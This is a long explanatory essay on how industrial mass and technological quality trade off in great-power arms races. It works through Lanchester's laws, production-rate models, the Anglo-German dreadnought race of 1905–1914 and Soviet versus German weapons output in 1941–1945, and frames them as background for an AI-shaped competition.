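# Industrial mass and technological quality in great-power contests, and what they suggest for a race shaped by AI

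## What mass and quality mean, and how one offsets the other

Great powers that arm against each other have to divide limited money, labour and factory space between building more weapons and building better ones. A navy with a fixed budget might order eight ships of a proven design or five of a new one. An air force can keep an old fighter in production, or shut the line for a year to retool for its successor. Historians still argue over how much numbers and technology each contributed to the results of past contests. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of when building more beats building better, because it could make individual weapons more effective and also help factories produce far more of them.

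Mass is the quantity of weapons, ships, vehicles or munitions that a side can build, field and replace. It is fairly easy to count. Quality is harder to define, partly because the word can mean a weapon's performance, the skill of its users or the efficiency of the economy behind it.

From here on, quality means how much one unit achieves through its design and the skill of those who use it. A weapon's performance includes its range, accuracy, armour and reliability, and engineers can measure much of this on a test range. Skill covers the training of crews, the competence of commanders and the work of the mechanics who keep machines running. Performance and skill depend on each other, since a gun that can hit at three kilometres is of little use to a crew that cannot find a target at that distance.

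Economic efficiency is output per worker, or per unit of input, across a whole economy. It differs from total output because a country with many workers can produce a great deal even if each of them produces little. It also differs from the quality of what is produced. An inefficient economy can still make excellent weapons if the government gives its best engineers and materials to the arms industry, and an efficient one can make mediocre weapons in bulk. Efficiency gives a country more to spend on either the quantity or the quality of its weapons.

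### The square law

Attempts to quantify the trade-off usually start with a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Lanchester argued that when men fight with swords along an unbroken line, each faces roughly one opponent, whatever the size of the army behind the line. With firearms, many men can shoot at one, so each soldier in the smaller force comes under heavier fire than each soldier in the larger one.

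Let A and B be the numbers of units on two sides. Let a be the number of B's units that one of A's units destroys in a unit of time, and let b be the same for B's units firing at A. Then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are firing and how good they are. Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB gives −abAB on the right-hand side of both. The two left-hand sides must therefore be equal, which means that the quantity

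aA² − bB²

does not change during the battle. If it is positive at the start, only B can fall to zero, and A wins. If it is negative, B wins. A force's fighting strength is thus its quality per unit times the square of its numbers, and this is Lanchester's square law.

Suppose 1,000 units face 2,000. The smaller force matches the larger when a × 1,000² equals b × 2,000², where a and b are the effectiveness of each unit in the smaller and larger force. Its units must therefore be four times as good. At exactly four times, the two forces wear each other down and neither wins, so the smaller one needs slightly more than that to win.

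If the units are equally good, the larger force wins with fewer losses. When 2,000 units fight 1,000, the formula for survivors in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) gives the square root of 2,000² − 1,000², or about 1,732. The larger force therefore loses about 268 units while destroying all 1,000 of the enemy's. In the opening exchange, it destroys twice as many units as it loses. Because the smaller force is also half the size, it shrinks four times as fast in proportion. The larger force's advantage then grows with every further exchange.

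Lanchester's own example was a machine gun with the effect of sixteen rifles. Under the square law, replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners, rather than the 63 or so you would get by dividing 1,000 by 16. The enemy has a quarter as many targets and directs four times as much fire at each, so a gunner survives a quarter as long as a rifleman would. Because he has sixteen times the effect for a quarter of the time, each gunner is worth four riflemen.

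### The linear law

Some kinds of fighting do not allow this concentration of fire. Gunners who shell a wood because they know that the enemy is somewhere inside it are not aiming at anyone, and their chance of hitting something rises with the number of men in the wood. A side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The quantity aA − bB now stays constant, so strength is quality times numbers, with numbers no longer squared. A large force still fires more shells, but it also presents more targets, and the two effects partly cancel. Hand-to-hand fighting gives the same result because only matched pairs can fight at any moment.

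| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Quality per unit that 1,000 need to match 2,000 | 4 times | 2 times |
| Quality per unit that 1,000 need to match 3,000 | 9 times | 3 times |
| Survivors when 2,000 beat 1,000 of equal quality | about 1,732 | 1,000 |

Which law applies can change during a battle. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each again worth sixteen riflemen, against 1,200 men with rifles. At long range, where both sides fire at areas, the gunners win because their strength is 1,600 against 1,200. If the riflemen rush forward until both sides can aim at individual targets, the riflemen win even if they lose half their number on the way, because their strength is then 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000. It therefore helps the side with mass to force an open fight at close quarters, and the side with quality to prevent one.

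Governments with limited budgets have to choose between better weapons and more of them. If one weapon costs twice as much as another, a fixed budget buys half as many, so each must be four times as good to break even under the square law and twice as good under the linear law. The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, an Australian commentary on a hypothetical air campaign, applies this reasoning to a Chinese air force whose opponent has a 27-to-1 advantage in quality. China would not need to close the whole gap, and its best course would depend on whether narrowing the gap was cheaper than adding aircraft.

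When one side uses a weapon to stop the other's, analysts use a simpler figure, the cost-exchange ratio. It is the amount the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by the amount the attacker spent on it. If a defender spends $100 to stop a $20 weapon, the ratio is five.

### Replacements from factories

Lanchester's equations describe one battle, which both sides fight with what they brought. In a war, new units keep arriving. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, allowed for this with a term for the rate at which friendly troops enter combat. If both sides have factories, and A's deliver p units a month while B's deliver q, the equations become

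dA/dt = p − bB

dB/dt = q − aA

Counting A from q/a and B from p/b, instead of from zero, turns these back into the original pair, so they are easy to solve. When the units on both sides are equally good, and each destroys c enemy units a month, the winner is the side with the larger total of

opening stock + (monthly output ÷ c)

Dividing by c is the same as multiplying by the average number of months one unit needs to destroy one opponent. If that takes ten months, ten months of production count as much as the same number of weapons in service on the first day.

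In a hypothetical war, one side starts with 2,000 units and builds 50 a month, while the other starts with 1,000 and builds 200 a month. If a unit takes two months to destroy an opponent, each side's opening stock plus two months of production comes to 2,100 and 1,400. The side with the larger opening stock wins in about six weeks, before the other's factories can make much difference. If a unit takes ten months, the totals with ten months of production are 2,500 and 3,000, and the side with the larger factories wins after about 21 months. The weapons and opening stocks are the same in both cases, so the outcome changes only because the pace of destruction does.

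This is why production matters more as a war lengthens. It matters most in attrition, where each side tries to destroy forces faster than the other can replace them. In a war so slow that the opening stocks hardly matter, the outcome depends on whether ap² is larger than bq². The square law then applies to production rates as it did to army sizes, so a country that builds half as many units as its rival needs each one to be four times as good.

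The calculation assumes that factories are already running at full output, which peacetime arms industries seldom do. *European Defence Readiness* (Kancs, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates how long European countries would need to rebuild their 1990 weapon stocks. It divides the number of weapons wanted by annual production and adds the lead time before deliveries begin. Tanks would take about 24 years at an efficient peacetime rate with one shift a day, and about 16 years with as many shifts as existing plants can run. Combat aircraft would take 16.5 and 11 years respectively. Kancs had no comparable European production rates and used American ones, so the true times are probably longer.

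Extra shifts cut the wait by only about a third. To cut it much further, a country has to build new plants or convert civilian ones, and the number of weapons it has in service gives little idea of how fast it could do so.

### Limits of the model, and tests on real battles

Lanchester knew that his equations left out a lot. The constants a and b can reflect a rifle's rate of fire, but he thought training and morale could not be put into an equation, just as the quality of wine cannot be judged by weighing it. The square law also fails when part of a force cannot bring its weapons to bear, as when the enemy has dug in. Lanchester expected the law to fit fleets better than armies, because a naval gunner always aims at a particular ship.

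Skill can matter in a way that a higher value of a or b does not capture, because good commanders can affect how many of the enemy get to fight. In *Lanchester combat models*, the mathematician Niall MacKay (2005) considers a force whose units are three times as good as the enemy's but half as numerous. It loses a single open battle because its quality advantage of three is less than four, the square of the enemy's numerical advantage. If it can catch the enemy's two halves one after the other, it destroys both and keeps nearly 60 per cent of its own units.

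MacKay also describes a case in which numbers are partly wasted without any such manoeuvre. When a few very effective units fight a crowd of enemies around them, they have plenty of targets, but most of the crowd has nothing to shoot at. Early on, the fight follows a law close to the linear one, even though both sides are using aimed fire.

Lanchester's laws may also be a poor fit for missiles and drones. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, notes that the laws assume continuous fire, in which each bullet or shell does a little damage. Missiles and drones arrive in salvos. Each one is more likely to hit and does more damage, but defenders can shoot some of them down. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes wrote separate equations for salvos, in which a weaker but dispersed fleet that fires first can destroy a stronger one. This complicates any claim that swarms of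 cheap drones will benefit from the square law.

Researchers have tested the laws on the few battles with good daily records. Engel used the 1945 fighting on Iwo Jima and concluded that the square-law equations, with arriving troops included, were valid there. But *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a later reanalysis that tried three laws on Iwo Jima and scored each by R², a statistic that equals 1 when a formula reproduces the data perfectly. The square law scored 0.99, the linear law 0.90, and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, 0.94. Because all three fit the data well, the battle is weak evidence for choosing one law over the others.

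Larger battles have been less kind to the theory:

- For Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45, Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others.
- *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), which added air sorties and covered the whole campaign, rejected both the square and the linear law.
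- For the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War, Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that the data did not fit a single constant rate of loss.

Some of this is unsurprising. As MacKay remarks, a battle that met the model's conditions would be a constant, tactically blind slaughter, in which nobody would keep accurate daily figures. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of small engagements.

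If Lanchester was right about how firearms and long range changed warfare, numbers should matter more in modern battles than in older ones. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on historical battles, compared the ratio of the two sides' forces with the ratio of their losses and found much the same relationship in combat from 1600 to 1900 as from 1904 to 1991. Armies in the earlier period already had muskets and cannon, so the comparison does not test Lanchester's contrast with the age of swords, but it shows no sign of the growing advantage from numbers that his theory would suggest.

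Other researchers have estimated the exponent from battle data instead of fixing it at one or two. MacKay reports that Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of about 0.7. With that exponent, a force half the size of its enemy would need only about 1.6 times the quality per unit to match it. But the best-fitting values vary so much from battle to battle that MacKay thinks this kind of model is of little use for predicting a single battle.

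The factor of four is therefore best read as the quality advantage needed to offset inferior numbers when conditions suit the larger side almost perfectly. Real forces have often fought under conditions that suited it less. The argument about replacements is more secure because it mostly requires losses to be large compared with opening stocks, which depends little on which exponent is correct.

### Two measures of national strength

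Comparing whole countries takes a broader measure than a count of units. According to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, conflict researchers most often use the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. It averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country would score 1 if it held the entire world total of all six.

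This example uses invented figures, here and below, for a world with only two countries. The populous one has 200 million people and a gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year) of $2,000 billion. The rich one has 20 million people and half the GDP.

| | Populous country | Rich country | Populous country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 200 | 20 | 0.91 |
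| Urban population (millions) | 80 | 16 | 0.83 |
| Iron and steel (million tonnes) | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Energy (million tonnes of coal equivalent) | 400 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Troops (thousands) | 1,000 | 250 | 0.80 |
| Military spending ($ billion) | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| **CINC** | **0.73** | **0.27** | **0.73** |

The populous country is nearly three times as strong on this index. CINC measures mass almost entirely, since three of its six components count people and none directly measures how much a worker produces or how good a weapon is.

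The alternative is to estimate net resources, meaning what a country has left after the costs of producing, feeding its people and keeping order. GDP overstates the net resources of a poor, populous country because it includes the grain its farmers eat, which cannot support an army. Few governments publish figures for all these costs, so a common shortcut is to multiply GDP by GDP per person, which accounts for economic efficiency as well as size. Income per head serves as a rough sign of how much output is free for other uses.

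In the example, GDP per person is $10,000 in the populous country and $50,000 in the rich one. Multiplying each figure by the country's GDP in billions of dollars gives 20 million and 50 million. The units have no meaning, but the rich country's product is two and a half times the populous country's, even with half the GDP. The product equals GDP squared divided by population, so a country with half its rival's GDP has the larger product whenever it has less than a quarter of its rival's people.

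That is a heavy discount for population, as subtracting costs instead shows. Suppose unavoidable costs are $2,000 a person in both countries. The populous one then has $1,600 billion left and the rich one $960 billion, the reverse of the order multiplication gives. The rich country moves ahead only when costs pass about $5,600 a person. For it to lead by two and a half to one, as it does under multiplication, costs would have to be about $8,300 a person, more than four-fifths of everything the populous country produces.

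*The Balance of Power and War* describes the "surplus domestic product" of Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, which subtracts from GDP the minimum cost of keeping the population alive. That cost is smaller than the full set of costs subtracted to calculate net resources, so this measure lowers the scores of populous countries less. The chapter also finds that the various measures of power correlate strongly with one another, and that the choice between them seldom makes a large difference to research. The choice matters most for pairs like the one above, in which one country has more people and the other has higher output per head.

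## Britain and Germany's battleship race, 1905 to 1914

A large stock of weapons loses much of its value if a new design makes it obsolete. Britain had the world's largest navy in December 1906, when HMS Dreadnought entered service and outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own. Over the next eight years Britain and Germany each built a new fleet of similar ships, called dreadnoughts.

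Laws of 1898 and 1900 had already committed Germany to a battle fleet for the North Sea. Bönker (2015) explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* that Germany's navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, enough to deter Britain and press it to accept Germany as an equal. According to Seligmann (2016) in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would need at least 90 battleships to face 60 German ones, and that it could neither pay for nor crew that many.

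### What the Dreadnought changed

Battleships before the Dreadnought mixed a few heavy guns with many medium ones. Germany's battleships of 1905 carried four 11-inch guns and fourteen smaller ones, according to Hansard (1909), the official record of the British Parliament. The Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns.

The change was a response to longer fighting ranges. Torpedoes had made it dangerous to fight at close quarters, and gunners were learning to hit from further away. To find the distance, they fired several guns together, watched where the shells splashed and corrected their aim. Shells from guns of different sizes fly differently, and from far off an observer cannot easily tell their splashes apart. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the naval officer Reginald Bacon therefore argued for at least eight guns of one size. The Dreadnought also had electrical instruments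 that sent ranges from the observers to the turrets. Its steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots, about three more than older battleships, so it could often choose the distance at which to fight.

The ship cost about £1.8 million, under 10% more than the British battleships ordered just before it. Germany had been building smaller ships, and its cost per battleship rose by about half, from some 24 million marks to 37 million (also about £1.8 million). The new ships were too large for the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea, so Germany also had to pay to enlarge it.

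### How much of Britain's lead was left

In early 1908 Britain had ten dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had five. (Battlecruisers carried similar guns but traded armour for speed.) Britain's lead in older ships was far larger, and critics feared that the navy had sacrificed it and let Germany start almost level. The new design had reduced the value of both countries' older ships, so, as in the earlier calculation about replacements, the rate of building mattered more.

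The older ships still had fighting value. The Spectator (1908) argued that it would be fatal to count only dreadnoughts, and the square law shows roughly why. If one dreadnought had two and a half times the fighting value of an older battleship, in proportion to their numbers of heavy guns, ten dreadnoughts would match about 16 older ships. This estimate probably overstates the older ships' value, because it ignores the dreadnoughts' greater speed and better shooting at long range.

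Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, took a middle position in a speech recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909). He compared battleships to factory machines. A better machine does not make the old ones useless, but it makes them worth scrapping sooner. Britain had about fifty battleships and could not keep them all and add a dozen new ones without a huge increase in crews and dockyards. Each new ship would in practice replace an old one, so Britain's lead in old ships would disappear within a few years, whatever they were worth in battle.

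Japan and the United States were already working on ships like the dreadnought, so Britain could not have kept its lead by declining to build one. Britain moved first and had its first dreadnought in service about three years before Germany did.

### The scare of 1909

Germany's navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and a 1908 amendment raised this to four a year until 1911. Britain ordered only two in 1908. In July 1909 McKenna told Parliament that since 1905 Germany had provided for 14 armoured ships and Britain for 12 (Hansard, 1909).

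By then Britain was in a panic about secret German building. In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Seligmann traces the panic to reports that German yards had begun work on ships of the 1909 programme months early. Some reports came from the British naval attaché in Berlin, and others from Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms firm Vickers. Dawson walked out on the ice in front of a Danzig shipyard and saw work under way on the keel of a battleship that the yard was not due to start for weeks.

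The Admiralty assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. In March 1909 McKenna warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by April 1912, while Britain would have 16 if it ordered only the four ships already planned for 1909. Some admirals thought Germany could reach 21. The public demanded eight new ships, and the government eventually agreed.

The reports were accurate, but London was wrong to conclude that Germany was sprinting ahead. Tirpitz had promised two contracts early, partly to get a better price and partly because the yard in Danzig was running out of work. Epkenhans (2004), a historian of the German navy, found that a dockyard director there had warned Tirpitz that mass dismissals might cause unrest. Germany had ten of the new ships in spring 1912.

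The table below totals the completions listed in *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*, from Naval-History.Net. The list puts most classes under the year of their first ship, so it counts some British and German ships too early.

| End of year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| 1908 | 4 | 0 |
| 1909 | 7 | 4 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 |
| 1911 | 14 | 11 |
| 1912 | 25 | 16 |
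| 1913 | 27 | 17 |
| 1914 | 34 | 22 |

Britain never lost the lead, but its relative lead was smallest around the end of 1911. The eight ships of 1909 widened it again. Yards had laid down all eight by May 1910, and the list shows them complete by the end of 1912.

### Guns, armour and empty slips

Both governments had more trouble with guns and armour than with hulls. Yards that built merchant ships could also build the hulls and engines of warships, but heavy guns, turrets and armour plate had no civilian use, as McKenna pointed out, so there was less spare capacity to make them. Turrets took longer to make than the ships that carried them. Britain finished the Dreadnought in 14 months partly by using guns and turrets ordered for two other battleships. Japan was short of 12-inch guns, so it armed its first two ships of the new type mostly with 10-inch guns.

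Krupp worried the Admiralty because it made most of the German navy's heavy guns and had spent more than 28 million marks between 1903 and 1908 on enlarging its works in Essen. In July 1908 the head of British naval intelligence estimated that Germany could soon start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. The Admiralty put Britain's maximum at six a year, with delivery in two years.

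German yards in fact took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship. Seligmann gives two reasons for this, which British intelligence had largely missed. The German navy kept changing designs and was late with inspections, and nearly all its armour came from a single combine, which had little incentive to deliver on time.

Epkenhans adds a third reason, the market for ships. British yards had plenty of merchant and foreign orders, so they wanted to clear each slip (the sloping berth on which a hull is built) for the next customer. German yards had too little work. Tirpitz told the Kaiser in 1911 that many of their slips stood empty and that the yards had no interest in finishing quickly. To get ships in two years instead of three, the navy would have to guarantee the yards a steady flow of orders. It could do that for at most three yards, and the others would have to give up.

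German shipyards had expanded because Tirpitz encouraged them to expect a great future. Between 1899 and 1913, the number of German slips longer than 200 metres rose from three to twenty. But Germany's share of world shipbuilding rose only from 9.3 to 10.8 per cent between 1900 and 1911, while Britain's rose from 64.3 to 69.5 per cent. German yards competed so hard for the few naval contracts that they built warships below cost, and by the eve of the war only one of the warship yards still paid a dividend.

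### Why Germany slowed down

Germany started fewer large ships after 1911. The 1908 amendment had provided for this drop, which Tirpitz wanted to prevent. In 1912 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed another amendment that raised the planned fleet to 61 battleships and large cruisers. Each ship was due for replacement after 20 years, so this meant building about three a year in the long run, instead of four.

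The yards were desperate for orders, so shipyard capacity does not explain the slowdown. Slow deliveries of armour delayed individual ships but did not stop the government from ordering more.

Money was a more serious limit. The German naval budget rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909. The central government's revenue came mainly from tariffs, indirect taxes and payments from the German states. When Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow tried to introduce an inheritance tax, large landowners helped to defeat it, and Bülow resigned in 1909. Epkenhans concludes that after this failure Germany could hardly have paid for a faster programme. Tirpitz had to press the yards for still lower prices to afford the ships already planned.

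Britain faced the same problem and solved it with the "People's Budget", which raised taxes on high incomes and land and set off a constitutional crisis. Its naval estimates rose from £35.1 million in 1909–10 to £40.6 million (Hansard, 1910) the following year. That increase equalled more than a quarter of the German naval budget.

The gap in total spending was smaller than it looks. Germany's 419 million marks were worth about £20.5 million. According to McKenna, £9 million of the British total went on higher pay for volunteers and on items such as pensions that Germany charged to civilian departments. Without that sum, British spending in 1909 was only about a quarter higher than Germany's. Britain's advantage was that it could raise additional money faster.

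The army also needed a growing share of German revenue. Bülow had come to believe that even Germany could not afford both a strong army and a strong navy, and Britain's agreements with France and Russia made strengthening the army more urgent. In 1913 the Reichstag approved a very large expansion of the army and a special levy on wealth to help pay for it. The levy showed that Germany could tax the rich when enough politicians thought the purpose vital. This suggests that priorities limited its naval spending as much as wealth did, and that a country without hostile neighbours on land might have kept up the race for longer.

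### The count in August 1914

When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, by Bönker's count. The Naval-History.Net list gives 34 and 24 for ships "completed or completing". The British figure includes two battleships that Britain seized from Turkey, and the German figure includes two battlecruisers that Germany did not finish until 1915 and 1917.

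If those two are left out, Germany's 22 ships come to 65 per cent of Britain's 34, almost exactly the ratio Tirpitz wanted. Bönker's wider count gives 58 per cent, because Britain had many more ships still to come. Tirpitz got close to his target but still failed, because Britain neither made concessions nor gave up the race.

The race fits the idea that a leap in quality devalues existing weapons, after which the side with more shipyards and revenue rebuilds its lead. But it was a fairly easy test of that idea, because Britain made the leap itself and had a head start. The result also depended on particular industries rather than industrial mass in general. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, but Britain had busier shipyards and a more flexible tax system.

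Britain also strengthened its position against Germany by bringing battleships home, which better relations with France had made safer. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* notes that the number of British battleships in home waters rose from 16 to 25 between the start of 1904 and the end of 1905. Most of the increase came from redeployment.

Some historians, including Nicholas Lambert, doubt that Germany was the Admiralty's main concern. In their view, British planners worried more about French and Russian cruisers attacking trade, and used the German threat to get money. Seligmann replies that Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet by 1905, and that Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914, all of which it stationed against Germany. Bönker's account is compatible with part of each view. In it, other rivals shaped British policy until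 after 1906, and Germany had become a main concern by 1908. That dating seems the most persuasive, since the great jump in British orders came only in 1909.

### What Jutland showed about quality

Tirpitz had hoped to compete in numbers alone. Seligmann stresses that Britain also kept making its ships larger and better armed. Six of the eight ships ordered in 1909 had 13.5-inch guns, while Germany was still fitting 11-inch and 12-inch guns. German designers put more weight into armour.

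| Class or ship | Main guns | Thickest side armour | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships** | | | |
| Bellerophon (Britain, 1909) | 10 × 12-inch | 10 inches | 21 knots |
| Westfalen (Germany, 1909) | 12 × 11-inch | 12 inches | 19 knots |
| Orion (Britain, 1912) | 10 × 13.5-inch | 12 inches | 21 knots |
| Kaiser (Germany, 1912) | 10 × 12-inch | 14 inches | 21 knots |
| **Battlecruisers** | | | |
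| Indefatigable (Britain, 1911) | 8 × 12-inch | 6 inches | 25 knots |
| Moltke (Germany, 1911) | 10 × 11-inch | 10.7 inches | 25 knots |
| Queen Mary (Britain, 1913) | 8 × 13.5-inch | 9 inches | 27 knots |
| Seydlitz (Germany, 1913) | 10 × 11-inch | 12 inches | 26 knots |

The two main fleets met only once in strength, off Jutland in Denmark on 31 May 1916. Britain brought 28 dreadnoughts and nine battlecruisers, and Germany brought 16 and five. Under the square law, German ships would have had to be about three times as good as British ones to offset Britain's advantage in numbers. Germany also brought six older battleships, which slowed its fleet, and lost one of them to a torpedo.

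Ship for ship, the Germans did better. The British battlecruisers Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible blew up, while Germany lost one battlecruiser, the Lützow. Britain lost about 6,000 men and Germany about 2,500. The German battlecruiser Seydlitz took more than 20 heavy hits and still got home.

Unsafe handling of propellant probably contributed more than thin armour to the loss of British battlecruisers at Jutland. To fire faster, British crews had stacked propellant charges outside the magazines and left protective doors open, so a fire in a turret could spread to the magazine below. The German navy had tightened its rules after a turret fire on the Seydlitz in 1915. Many British shells also broke up against armour instead of piercing it. A good part of the German advantage therefore came from training and ammunition rather than ship design. No dreadnought battleship sank on either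 side. British naval constructors later examined the Baden, one of Germany's newest battleships, and found it not significantly better than British ships of the same period, according to Weapons and Warfare.

Germany's better results did not change the balance at sea, because Britain had enough ships to withstand its losses. On the evening of 2 June, the British commander had 24 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers ready to sail, and the German commander had 10. The British blockade of Germany went on as before.

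## Soviet and German arms production, 1941 to 1945

Britain won the battleship race with busier shipyards and more flexible taxes than Germany had. The Soviet Union had no such economic advantage when Germany invaded it on 22 June 1941, and within months it lost many of its industrial regions. It still made more of almost every kind of weapon than Germany did. In *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000), the economic historian Mark Harrison tried to explain how.

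Just before the war, about 20 million people worked in Soviet industry, construction and transport, and about 18.6 million in Germany's. Soviet workers produced much less per head. An older comparison puts their productivity in industry at about 80 per cent of the German level, but Harrison leans towards a later one that puts it at 40 per cent at most. In 1940 the Soviet Union made nearly as much steel as Germany but less than half as many metal-cutting machine tools. (The heading of Harrison's table has the two countries the wrong way round.)

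The invasion widened Germany's economic lead over the Soviet Union. German forces overran territory where about 85 million people had lived in 1939. Harrison (1998) estimates in *The economics of World War II* that Soviet GDP fell by a third between 1940 and 1942, which left Germany's economy one and a half times the size of the Soviet one.

| Thousands built | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
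|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combat aircraft** | | | | | | |
| Soviet Union | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 | 20.9 |
| Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 | 7.2 |
| **Tanks and self-propelled guns** | | | | | | |
| Soviet Union | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 4.4 |
| **Guns** | | | | | | |
| Soviet Union | 15 | 41 | 128 | 130 | 122 | 77 |
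| Germany | 6 | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 | 27 |

In 1942 the Soviet Union made nearly twice as many combat aircraft as Germany, four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns, and about three times as many guns, rifles and machine guns. The timing of this lead mattered because, according to Harrison, the fighting in the east was very evenly balanced from the autumn of 1941 to the summer of 1943. Soviet war production was within 5 per cent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, some 18 months before Germany's levelled off. Germany matched Soviet output of aircraft and exceeded it in guns in 1944, but by then it was losing on several fronts. Harrison does not argue that Soviet output decided the war by itself, since Germany had other enemies.

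These counts overstate the Soviet lead somewhat. The German figures leave out factories in occupied countries, above all Czechoslovakia, and about 14,500 of the 110,000 Soviet armoured vehicles were light tanks. Germany also built 939 submarines, with steel and labour that could have gone into weapons for the army. Allowing for all this would narrow the four-to-one gap in tanks but hardly close it.

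### Explanations that Harrison rejects

Richard Overy, a historian of the German war economy, showed that German civilian consumption had already fallen a good deal by 1941 and that Hitler was demanding far more weapons than he got. This contradicted historians' earlier view that Hitler planned for short wars and held back arms production before 1942 to spare civilians. The aircraft industry's workforce grew by 50 per cent, but its output of finished aircraft grew by only 15 per cent. Across the munitions industry, output per worker fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941.

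The size of the Soviet Union does not explain much either. It had 49 million farm workers whom it could in theory move into factories, against Germany's 11 million. But Soviet farming was so unproductive that nearly three-fifths of the workforce had to grow food. When the army and the factories took too many farm workers, the government soon had to send people back. The country also could not reach many of its minerals without large investments in transport.

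Germany relied more heavily on forced labour in its arms factories than the Soviet Union did. By 1944 it had 3.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war in war production, a third of the munitions workforce. The Soviet defence industry took on 853,000 workers in 1942, of whom only 68,000 were forced labourers. Prisoners in the Soviet Union more often worked in construction, logging, mining and farming.

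Harrison also finds the two countries' preparations for war broadly similar. Both had invested heavily in arms and heavy industry during the 1930s, and in 1940 they made comparable quantities of weapons. This comparison is the least convincing step in his argument. Soviet planners had mobilisation plans for all of industry, however unrealistic, while in August 1939 the German high command complained that most manufacturing had no such plan. The Soviet plan for 1941 also gave the defence industry more than 30 per cent of industrial investment. This earlier work may account for some of the speed of Soviet mobilisation in 1942.

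### Few models and long runs

Harrison keeps one explanation, mass production. A factory that makes one model for years sets up its machines once, and its workers get faster by repeating the same tasks. With interchangeable parts and special-purpose machine tools, it can also hire people with little training. But any change to the design interrupts production.

In January 1944 German factories were making 108 types of artillery, anti-tank guns, anti-aircraft guns, armoured vehicles and aircraft, while Soviet factories were making 34. Overy counted 425 models and variants of German aircraft in production at one point in the war, and 151 makes of lorry in the German army.

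Soviet factories built some aircraft in very long production runs. Between 1941 and 1945, 34 factories built about 143,000 aircraft of 23 models, and one of them built 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft. The eight largest runs supplied three-fifths of the total, but 62 smaller ones averaged only about 900 aircraft each, so even Soviet industry made many weapons in modest batches.

Overy blames Germany's slow start on a "bureaucratised economy" and too little commitment to mass production. Harrison accepts the point about mass production but doubts that bureaucracy made the difference, because the Soviet system was just as bureaucratic. He puts more weight on what the armed forces asked for. German officers wanted and got specialised weapons, a fine finish and frequent improvements. Soviet officers were willing to give up variety and the latest technology for large numbers of cheap weapons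 that conscripts could use in rough conditions.

Industrial traditions reinforced these preferences. Germany had 5.3 million people in artisan workshops, compared with 2.1 million in the Soviet Union, partly because Stalin's government had destroyed rural handicrafts in 1929 and 1930. His government later attacked craft practices in the factories, while the Nazi government expanded apprenticeships.

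Productivity rose sooner in the Soviet Union than in Germany. In Soviet engineering and metalworking, value added per hour worked was 82 per cent higher in 1942 than in 1940. Workers also put in about 36 per cent more hours, so value added per worker was nearly two and a half times its 1940 level. In Germany, output per munitions worker did not return to its 1939 level until 1942, or reach 160 per cent of that level until 1944. Harrison (1989), in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*, found that official Soviet statistics had understated industry's performance by a significant margin, so they do not seem to have exaggerated the wartime gains.

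All this fits the mass-production explanation but doesn't prove it. Harrison reaches it by ruling out other explanations, and his counts of weapon types come from 1944, when the Soviet lead was already shrinking. German factories raised their output of guns by 80 per cent and of combat aircraft by two-thirds between 1942 and 1943, before the government made its deepest cuts in the number of types. Making so many types probably slowed German production seriously, but other factors must have slowed it too.

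### Steel, machine tools and Speer

Albert Speer, who became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942, took credit for the growth that followed. Harrison finds little sign of a sudden improvement under him. After a poor 1941, German production returned to the gradual upward trend of 1939 and 1940. Speer cut the number of weapon types from 108 to 23, but only in early 1944.

In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the historian Adam Tooze goes further, arguing that the supply of steel largely set the pace of German arms production, and that Speer benefited from larger allocations of steel and from factories that others had started. British bombing of the Ruhr in 1943 disrupted supplies of steel and components, and arms output stopped growing for months. Germany had struggled with raw materials before the war too. According to Harrison, it put 60 per cent of its industrial investment between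 1937 and 1939 into replacing imported iron ore, oil and rubber.

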